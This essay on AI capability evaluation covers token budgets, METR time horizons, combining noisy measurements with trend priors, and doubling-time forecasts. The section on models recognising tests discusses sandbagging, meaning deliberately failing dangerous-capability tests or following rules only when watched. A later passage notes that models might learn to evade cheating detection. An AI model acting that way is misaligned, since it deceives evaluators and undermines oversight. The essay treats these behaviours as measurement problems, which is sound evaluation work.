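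Token caps affect the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. This number grew roughly with the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person 16 times as long should need about 7 to 16 times as many tokens. One of the cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

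Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger cap.

But the evidence supports the direction of this change much better than its size. AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that, without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task it tested.

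Outside cybersecurity, the benefit of more tokens varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from May 2025 to March 2026 with more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The raw gains are hard to compare because the usual budgets differ so much between benchmarks. The last column therefore converts each one to the gain for a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score.

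| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

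TerminalBench scores seem to gain little from a larger token budget, but the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely improved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems.

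*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence against large budgets. It tested ten leading models and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. However, it left out methods that compress the model's context, while AISI and McFadyen and colleagues used compaction. The disagreement may therefore come partly from how much information the models could retain, as on ARC-AGI-3.

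Lenient grading can also make a large budget look more useful than it is. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, up to 999 times. In the other half, they gave no such feedback but still counted a run as successful if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

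A user without an answer key can't pick out the best attempt, so the stricter grading better reflects the results they would get. For hacking, the generous grading is more realistic because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

### When a model recognizes the test

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Recognizing a test makes the score misleading only if the model behaves differently as a result. For example, it might hold back on a test of dangerous skills, or follow rules in a safety test that it would break in ordinary use.

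This possibility weakens failures as evidence about capability much more than it weakens successes. A model that solves a hard task without cheating has shown that it can do it, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it didn't try.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task. An able model succeeds on 90% of honest attempts, and an unable one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the model is able drops from 50% to 9%. Now suppose an able model has a 30% chance of deliberately failing every attempt. The chance that the model is able is then 27% after one failure and still 23% after five.

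Repeating the test hardly helps here because a model that holds back does so on every attempt. Tasks that closely resemble ordinary use, or records of what the model does for real users, would be more informative than another hundred runs. The 30% is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure for a current model.

### What better measurements cost

Reporting scores under several marking rules takes little extra work, since METR could calculate all three of Sol's horizons from the same runs. Reporting scores from several harnesses requires running the model again. ARC Prize now plans to publish both Standard and Provider Adapter results. For Astra, it ran six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and the twelve results cost about $359,000. Running only the best level in each harness would have cost $45,000.

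Checking transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, mostly takes staff time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs for its reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly thousand runs would take one person about four weeks of full-time work.

Flagging saves most of that time but can miss cheating that doesn't look suspicious. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the detected cheating rate would then be hard to interpret.

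Larger token budgets can be affordable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Costs rise quickly on harder tasks, and evaluators need to decide when scores have levelled off.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the final doubling must add less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is one or two runs. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points, so one lucky run can decide whether the model seems to have reached its limit. Evaluators would need more tasks or more repeats to apply such a rule with confidence.

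Irregular proposes choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is a good way to judge whether an attack is affordable, but it can understate a model's capability. Suppose a run costs $4 and succeeds 20% of the time with a small budget, and costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time with a large one. The small budget costs less per success, at $20 compared with $25, but the model succeeds only half as often with it.

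Scores from a new harness or budget also can't be compared with older models' scores unless the evaluator reruns those models. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the harness.

AISI avoids this problem by keeping its 2.5-million-token cap, although it accepts that the cap understates what models can do. But a fixed set-up eventually stops separating the leading models. Even under that cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. It would be better to run each new model in both the old set-up and the best one available, and to begin before the old one reaches that point. Otherwise few models will have useful scores in both, and evaluators won't be able to tell how much of a jump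 in scores came from the change in method.

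## Combining a weak measurement with the trend of earlier models

An evaluator with only a noisy measurement of a new model can also draw on results from many earlier models, the best of which have improved at a fairly steady rate. If that trend predicts a time horizon of about 8 hours for the next leading model, a measurement of 12 hours is plausible, but one of 200 hours is not. Statisticians call this background knowledge a prior. They combine it with the measurement as a weighted average, giving the prior more weight when the measurement is noisier.

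### What earlier models predict

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, found that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ h = a + t/d + e

Here h is a model's horizon in hours, t is its release date in months after a starting date, a is the line's height at the starting date, and d is the doubling time in months. The last term, e, is how many doublings the model lies above or below the line, so a model one doubling above it has twice the expected horizon and a model one doubling below has half. If the line is at 4 hours today and d is seven months, it will reach 5.4 hours in three months and 8 hours in seven.

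A prediction from this line can be wrong because the line is in the wrong place or because the new model lies off the line. Suppose ten models came out three months apart and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The usual regression formula gives the line an error of 0.34 doublings at the date of the next release. The error for the next model is √(0.34² + 0.5²), or 0.61 doublings. With 40 models over the same period, the line's error would halve to 0.17, but the error for the next model would only fall to 0.53, and it can't fall below 0.5 however many earlier models there are. The shaded band on a trend chart often shows only the line's uncertainty, so a new model can fall outside the band and still be consistent with the trend.

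Uncertainty about the slope matters more the further ahead one looks. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the ECI's scale (11 to 16). Over three months, uncertainty about the slope adds less than a point of error in either direction, while the ten best models in the paper were spread over nearly 5 points.

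A forecast several years ahead depends mostly on the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues' trend reaches a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Ho and colleagues' trend, which doubles every four or five months instead of every seven, reaches 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Over three years, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon about 15 times as long as a seven-month one, but over three months the ratio is only 1.25. People who disagree about 2029 can therefore still agree on roughly what to expect from a model released this month.

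The scatter of past results also overstates how much the models vary, because it includes measurement error. If past results scatter by 0.6 doublings and the typical measurement error was 0.4, the models themselves scatter by √(0.6² − 0.4²), or about 0.45. An evaluator who used 0.6 in the prior would count measurement error twice.

### Weighing the measurement against the prediction

METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66, makes a good example of a weak measurement. The interval spans log₂(66/5.3), or 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval normally spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the measurement's standard deviation is about 0.93 doublings. Suppose that the trend predicted 8 hours, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

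combined = (w₁T + w₂M) / (w₁ + w₂), where each weight is 1 / (standard deviation)²

T, the base-2 logarithm of the trend's prediction, is 3, and M, the base-2 logarithm of the measurement, is 3.585. The weights are 4 for the trend and 1.16 for the measurement, so the measurement gets 22% of the total weight. The combined value is 3.13, or about 8.8 hours. Its standard deviation is 1/√(w₁ + w₂), or 0.44 doublings, which gives a 95% range of 4.8 to 16 hours.

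If the trend's standard deviation is 1.5 doublings, its weight drops to 0.44 and the measurement gets 72% of the total. The combined estimate is then about 10.7 hours, with a range of 3.7 to 31. The data are the same in both cases, so anyone who publishes a combined estimate should also say how much uncertainty they gave the trend.

The real interval is lopsided, extending 1.2 doublings below 12 hours and 2.5 above. If we treat the two sides as halves of separate normal curves, the standard deviation is 0.60 doublings downwards and 1.25 upwards. The trend's prediction of 8 hours is on the shorter side, so the measurement is stronger evidence against it than the single standard deviation of 0.93 implies. With a trend uncertainty of 0.5, the most likely value rises from 8.8 hours to 9.4. If the trend had predicted 18 hours, which is equally far above 12 in doublings, the most likely value would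 be 17, because the data contain so little evidence against long horizons.

With the trend uncertainty of 1.5, the median estimate becomes about 13 hours. That is higher than both the prediction and the measurement, because so much of the probability lies in the long upper tail. Combining the prior directly with the model's passes and failures, without first summarizing them as an interval, would be better still.

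Weighting also doesn't correct errors that the trend and the measurement share. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

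An error like that moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance, so the slope doesn't change, but the trend's 8 hours and the measured 12 are both wrong by the same factor. The true value behind the combined estimate of 8.8 hours could be about 4 or about 20. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

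Averaging in doublings is a choice that affects the result. The midpoint between 8 and 32 hours is 16 hours on a logarithmic scale and 20 hours on a linear one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the objection to using ECI points as a unit applies to every measure of AI capability. If he is right, the weighting can still improve an estimate of the time horizon, but we could not use a result two doublings above the trend to judge how big a leap in capability the model was.

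### Why the leading model is probably overrated

Suppose five models all have a true horizon of 8 hours, and each measurement has an error of 0.93 doublings. By luck alone, the highest of the five results will be 1.16 standard deviations too high on average, so the apparent leader would score about 17 hours. With ten equal models, it would score about 22 hours. Real models do differ, and the top scorer is usually good as well as lucky, but luck still raises its score.

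The top four models in Epoch AI's early-September table were only 1.4 ECI points apart, from 161.1 to 162.5. Their intervals imply errors of about 1.8 points each. The scores of four equally capable models with independent errors of that size would typically span 3.8 points. This comparison is rough because some of the errors are shared, which would reduce the spread. Even so, measurement error alone could easily have decided the order.

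The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each result towards what other evidence predicts:

shrunk estimate = prediction + B × (measurement − prediction), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prediction and s is that of the measurement. This is the weighting formula rearranged, with B as the measurement's share of the weight. A precise result keeps most of its distance from the prediction and a noisy one loses most of it, which can reverse a ranking. In this example the trend predicts 8 hours for both models, and τ is 0.5 doublings:

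| | Measured horizon | Measurement error | B | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 hours | 0.93 doublings | 0.22 | 9.3 hours |
| Model B | 14 hours | 0.3 doublings | 0.74 | 12.1 hours |

Model A has the higher score, but B is the better bet.

Luck can also distort the trend. Ho and colleagues, for example, fit their frontier trend to the models with the highest estimated capability at release, a group that will include a disproportionate number of lucky results. If the effect of luck were constant, the line would be a little too high but have the right slope. However, the errors in time horizons have grown as models approached the limit of METR's tasks. Among five equally capable models, a standard error of 0.3 doublings raises the top result by 0.35 doublings on average, and a standard error of 0.93 raises it by 1.08. If the first error applied to an earlier group and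 the second to a later one, a line through the top result of each would rise about 0.7 doublings more than the models' capabilities did. Fitting the trend to all the models and accounting for each one's error would avoid most of this distortion.

### When the trend hides a real jump

Safety evaluators may be wrong to pull their estimates towards the trend. Their main job is to notice when a model has gained an ability that its safeguards can't handle, rather than to minimize the average error, and earlier models are a poor guide to that kind of change.

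Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 8 hours, the model's true horizon is 32 hours, and the measurement happens to give exactly 32 hours, with an uncertainty of 0.93 doublings. The evaluator's combined estimate is 10.9 hours, about a third longer than the trend predicted, even though the true horizon is four times as long as predicted.

Measurements are noisiest when a model is too capable for the test, which is especially likely if the model has jumped ahead of the trend. The formula therefore gives the measurement the least weight when a jump is most likely, which makes the problem worse. If the evaluator then adds the 10.9-hour estimate to the trend data as though it were a measurement, the prediction for the next model will be too low as well.

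Combining the measurement with the trend can have a large effect on decisions. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 16 hours. A measurement of 12 hours, with an error of 0.93 doublings, implies about a 33% chance that the model is above that threshold. Combining it with the trend's prediction of 8 hours, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, lowers the chance to about 2%, even though no more tasks have been run. The 2% is the better estimate if the assumptions about the trend are right, but nobody can be sure of them when a new kind of model appears.

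METR acknowledged this problem in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, even on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, but it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR also compared the result with other benchmark scores, manually scored tasks and its own impressions of the model. Such checks are valuable only if evaluators apply them equally to every result. If they recheck surprising scores and accept expected ones, the published results will follow the trend more closely than the models' actual capabilities do.

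One option is to publish the measurement, the prior and the combined estimate together, so that readers who distrust the trend can substitute their own prior. This takes almost no extra work, and there is no good reason not to do it. But a developer still has to decide which figure triggers the safeguards. The upper part of the raw interval is the safer choice when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than a false alarm, but using an upper limit as high as 66 hours would trigger the safeguards often.

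Another reply is to use a prior that allows for jumps. Suppose nine releases in ten follow the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and one in ten comes from a much wider distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The trend again predicts 8 hours:

| Measurement | Measurement error | Combined, ordinary prior | Combined, prior with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.93 doublings | 8.8 hours | 8.9 hours |
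| 32 hours | 0.93 doublings | 10.9 hours | 12.6 hours |
| 32 hours | 0.3 doublings | 22 hours | 30 hours |

After a precise result of 32 hours, the probability that the model has jumped rises from 10% to 88%, and the estimate stays close to the measurement. After a noisy result of 32 hours, it rises only to 17%. The chance that the model is above 16 hours is still 22% with the prior that allows for jumps, compared with 10% with the ordinary prior, and that difference might be enough to change a decision. But changing the prior can't reveal a jump that the measurement is too weak to show. An evaluator who gets a high, noisy score should run more tests before arguing about the prior.

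The one-in-ten figure is also hard to justify from history. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that the faster progress of 2025 may have been a single bump when o3 came out, followed by something closer to the historical rate. It reports no very large jumps that year, despite much bigger training runs. The only jump thezvi allows for in the public models came with Claude Mythos in 2026. Two possible jumps in about a year are too few to estimate how often jumps happen.

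### Predicting from scores or training instead of dates

A trend over time misses jumps because it uses only a model's release date. A prediction that also uses the model's benchmark scores or the computing power used in its training might catch them. Suppose the trend predicts 8 hours, but the model's ECI is 10 points higher than expected for its release date. At 5 points per doubling, that is two doublings, which raises the prediction to 32 hours. If the measurement is also 32 hours, the combined estimate stays at 32 and the jump remains visible.

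This approach comes from Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores from training compute and other measures.

Ho and colleagues later tested how well benchmark scores predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 85% for overall capability. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both results. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average, even though both it and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Relying on a single benchmark instead of several is therefore risky.

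The relationship they found was horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in the paper's units and the horizon comes out in minutes. These are its values for some well-known models, next to METR's results on its original task set:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from capability | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
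| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |

Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, so the table isn't an independent test. The formula's predictions are too low for both Claude models, by half in one case, and too high for GPT-5. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models do better at coding than their overall capability predicts. An evaluator using this method for a new Claude model should probably adjust the prediction upwards, though two models are weak evidence for how much.

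The relationship may also fail outside the range where anyone has checked it. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's capability index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. METR's tasks in early 2026 were too short to confirm an estimate that high.

Measures of training have a different weakness, in that they can miss progress from later stages. In 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity after the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also from thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. A forecast based on it would have shown hardly any progress over that period, but GPT-5 was already more than 20 ECI points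 above GPT-4. Most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length.

The measure improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so it might have given warning of a jump. But it depends on the text chosen and on how each model splits words into tokens, which makes comparisons between companies difficult. It works best as an extra warning sign within one company's series of models.

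### How past forecasts turned out

The best guide to how much to trust a trend is how far it has missed in the past. GPT-5 is a convenient test because it came out five months after METR published the seven-month trend. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives only 1 hour 36 minutes for GPT-5. Extending it from o3, which was released later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives 2 hours 13 minutes, which is almost exactly right. We would expect this result if o3 jumped above the trend and progress then continued at its usual rate.

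The same calculation for the next few models gives less comfortable results:

| Model | Starting point | Seven-month trend predicts | METR's estimate | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3 | 2 h 13 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 h 12 min | 2 h 42 min | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 h 15 min | 4 h 49 min | +0.6 |
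| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 6 h | About 12 h | +1.0 |

The root-mean-square miss is about 0.6 doublings. Part of that is measurement error, and METR changed its task set before testing Opus 4.6, so it is reasonable to assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for a release a few months ahead. But the two largest misses were in the same direction, which suggests that a doubling time of seven months was too slow as well as imprecise.

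Earlier forecasts had erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August that year. Commenters on tdo's post noted that it was about 75%. One added that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would get there in time. None did, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only months later than the scenario had predicted.

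METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how quickly an extrapolation can go out of date. If time horizons doubled every four months, much faster than the historical trend, that model's 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to 7.6 hours by May 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours by February. This doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which was about the risk from OpenAI's further development. But a developer that used the trend to predict what competitors could soon do would have underestimated them.

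Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the best documented of these. In January, the trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her median at 24 hours because progress might have sped up. On 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it.

She relied on more than that one noisy estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, work that would take people weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, but the shortage of long tasks in METR's set could not explain the agents' success on them.

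Later results support the direction of her revision more clearly than its size. Extending the seven-month trend from Opus 4.5 gives only about 7 hours for spring 2026, but METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above the 15 hours she gave as her 20th percentile for December. Todd's 30 to 40 hours, if it refers to a 50% horizon, is above her January median but well below 100 hours. METR's figure is a lower bound and Todd's is an extrapolation, so we can't tell from them which forecast was closer.

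Cotra's January forecast for the ECI has held up better. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year. By early September it had reached 162.5, close to the score of about 164 that a steady rise would have produced. Progress can therefore be close to the forecast on one measure even when it is well ahead on another.

People who follow AI research closely have made similar mistakes about its speed. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up development much, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up for Anthropic at 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

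The straight-line trend may also stop holding for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month of software work can usually be split among several people, while an hour of debugging can't. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces and coordinate with one another, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Their measured horizon would then rise sharply with little further gain in ability. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need, so that easily divided projects wouldn't count as very hard. Until someone tests such a measure, predictions beyond about 80 hours should allow more room for error above the trend than below it.

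## How much the newest models change the trend

Forecasts for dates years away depend mainly on the slope of the trend, and the slope depends heavily on the few newest models. These models are at the end of the chart, where an error changes the slope most, and evaluators have measured them least precisely.

### Why the last point matters most

A trend line works like a seesaw balanced at the average release date. Raising a point near the middle lifts the whole line a little but barely tilts it, while raising a point at the end tilts it a lot. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the effect of an error in one model is:

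change in slope = error × (t − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t is that model's release date, t̄ is the average release date, and the sum runs over all the models.

Suppose six models came out two months apart, starting at month 0, and their horizons doubled exactly every four months, a slope of 0.25 doublings a month. The average release date is month 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 25 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 25 = 70. If evaluators overestimate the last model's horizon by a factor of two, or one doubling, the slope rises by 5/70 to 0.321. The fitted doubling time falls from 4 months to about 3.1, so horizons seem to grow more than 14-fold a year instead of 8-fold. The same overestimate for the fourth model, released only a month from the average date, gives a doubling time of 3.8 months.

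METR's results are just as sensitive. A line through METR's January 2026 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of about 120 days. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours shortens it to about 109. The doubling time would be about 150 days at the lower limit of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) and 70 at the upper limit (66 hours). (These figures are rough, because the first four estimates predate METR's March correction.)

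That correction is another reason to be careful, because it lowered recent models' horizons more than earlier ones' (METR, 2026) and so changed the slope as well as the levels. In the six-model example, lowering the last two horizons by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 4 to 4.7 months.

Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. The 80% horizon provides a check because it is shorter, and METR has more tasks of that length. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, noted that Opus 4.6 lies roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. Since the jump appears at 50% but not at 80%, it could well be noise.

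Another check is to use a different measure of capability. Claude Mythos Preview stood out on METR's chart, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph by Naam that shows it not far off trend on the ECI. Noise could explain the difference, but the ECI covers many subjects, and Mythos may be unusually good at software.

### Why the published doubling times differ

METR and its researchers have published doubling times from 89 to 207 days. The table includes METR's January results on both task sets because comparing rows that differ in only one respect shows what changes the estimate.

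| Source | Release dates of the models | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
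| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models, including 2026 releases | Extended with longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the year the trend starts. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it from 196 days to 109. Switching to the new task set cuts it further, from 109 days to 89, or from 165 to 131 if the trend starts in 2023. METR describes that last change as 20% faster progress, but the doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes growth 26% faster. Part of the change between task sets may come from the choice of models, since METR re-estimated fewer of them on the new tasks.

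Adding the models from the rest of 2025 shortened the long-run doubling time only from 207 days to 196, because the six-year trend includes many other data points. Estimates over short periods are much less stable. In August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the two years together on the original tasks, shorter than either of Redwood's figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in the meantime, though differences in which models were included and how the trend was fitted may also have contributed.

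The 3.6-month estimate from Kinniment and colleagues is longer than the 89-day estimate from January, but this doesn't show that progress slowed. METR had both changed the tasks and added new models, and the headline figure alone doesn't separate these effects. Separating them would require fitting the January models on the November tasks, then adding the newer models.

People often quote a doubling time without saying which years it covers. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven. *METR Time Horizons* gives four months for 2024–25 and three for 2025 alone. These match METR's figures for periods that start a year earlier, so the post may have mislabeled them. Its author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 and eventually return to the seven-month trend. The November figure shows no sign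 of this so far, although a recent slowdown would have little effect on a fit to several years of data.

### Exponential or faster growth

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. If the doubling time is shrinking, growth is faster than exponential and forecast dates are much earlier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the doubling time is shrinking with a Bayesian version of item response theory. It estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the growth curve together, rather than fitting each AI model separately and then drawing a line through the results.

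The reanalysis tried four shapes for the growth curve. They predicted held-out results about equally well but gave very different forecasts:

| Growth of the 50% horizon | Reaches one month (95% range) | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, with a shrinking doubling time | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
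| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

An accelerating trend is hard to tell apart from a straight line over a short period. Suppose growth speeds up steadily over two years, from one doubling every five months to one every three. The best straight line through that curve stays within 0.27 doublings of it, about half the scatter of individual models. If both continue for another two years, they differ by 3.5 doublings, or a factor of 11. The gap within the data is also widest at the two ends, so much of the evidence has to come from the newest models, whose estimates are noisy.

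A commenter from METR objected that the analysis used only the newer task set, although METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that exponential growth or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted the curves to all the data, and the four shapes still scored about equally well. However, the early models introduced a kink that none of these smooth curves fit well, so a steady speed-up may be the wrong alternative to test. Progress could instead have been exponential at one rate and then at a faster one.

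*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reached a similar result with data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. After a penalty for the hyperbolic curve's extra parameter, the exponential got 55% of the statistical weight and the hyperbolic 45%. When the measure was instead the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, the hyperbolic curve got 99%. The author warned that these weights were quite sensitive to the choice of models. The human testers were also easier to beat on long tasks because METR's pay did not strongly reward finishing.

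The newest points can also make progress seem to be leveling off when it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that progress would level off. The next model released was well above the predicted curve. Growth will have to slow eventually, but the last few points on a chart are poor evidence of when it will.

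### When the slope is more certain than the levels

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor c only moves the line up or down:

log₂(ch) = log₂ h + log₂ c

A factor of 2.3 shifts the dates in a forecast without changing the slope. It equals 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, every threshold would arrive about five months earlier or later.

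Errors that are nearly the same for every model also have little effect on the trend. METR normally ignores people who failed a task, and counting their attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that many different curves relating success to task length give the same exponential trend in horizons.

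A dispute over the 80% horizon is a more extreme example. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For the newest model in one version of the data, probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. The commenter from METR replied that its method is already closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model using that definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought the reanalysis had counted errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

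Estimates of the levels therefore still differ by a large factor, but the reanalysis found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Under exponential growth, the dispute over levels moves the reanalysis's own date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. This is longer than the shift of at most about a year that the reanalysis reported in its conclusion.

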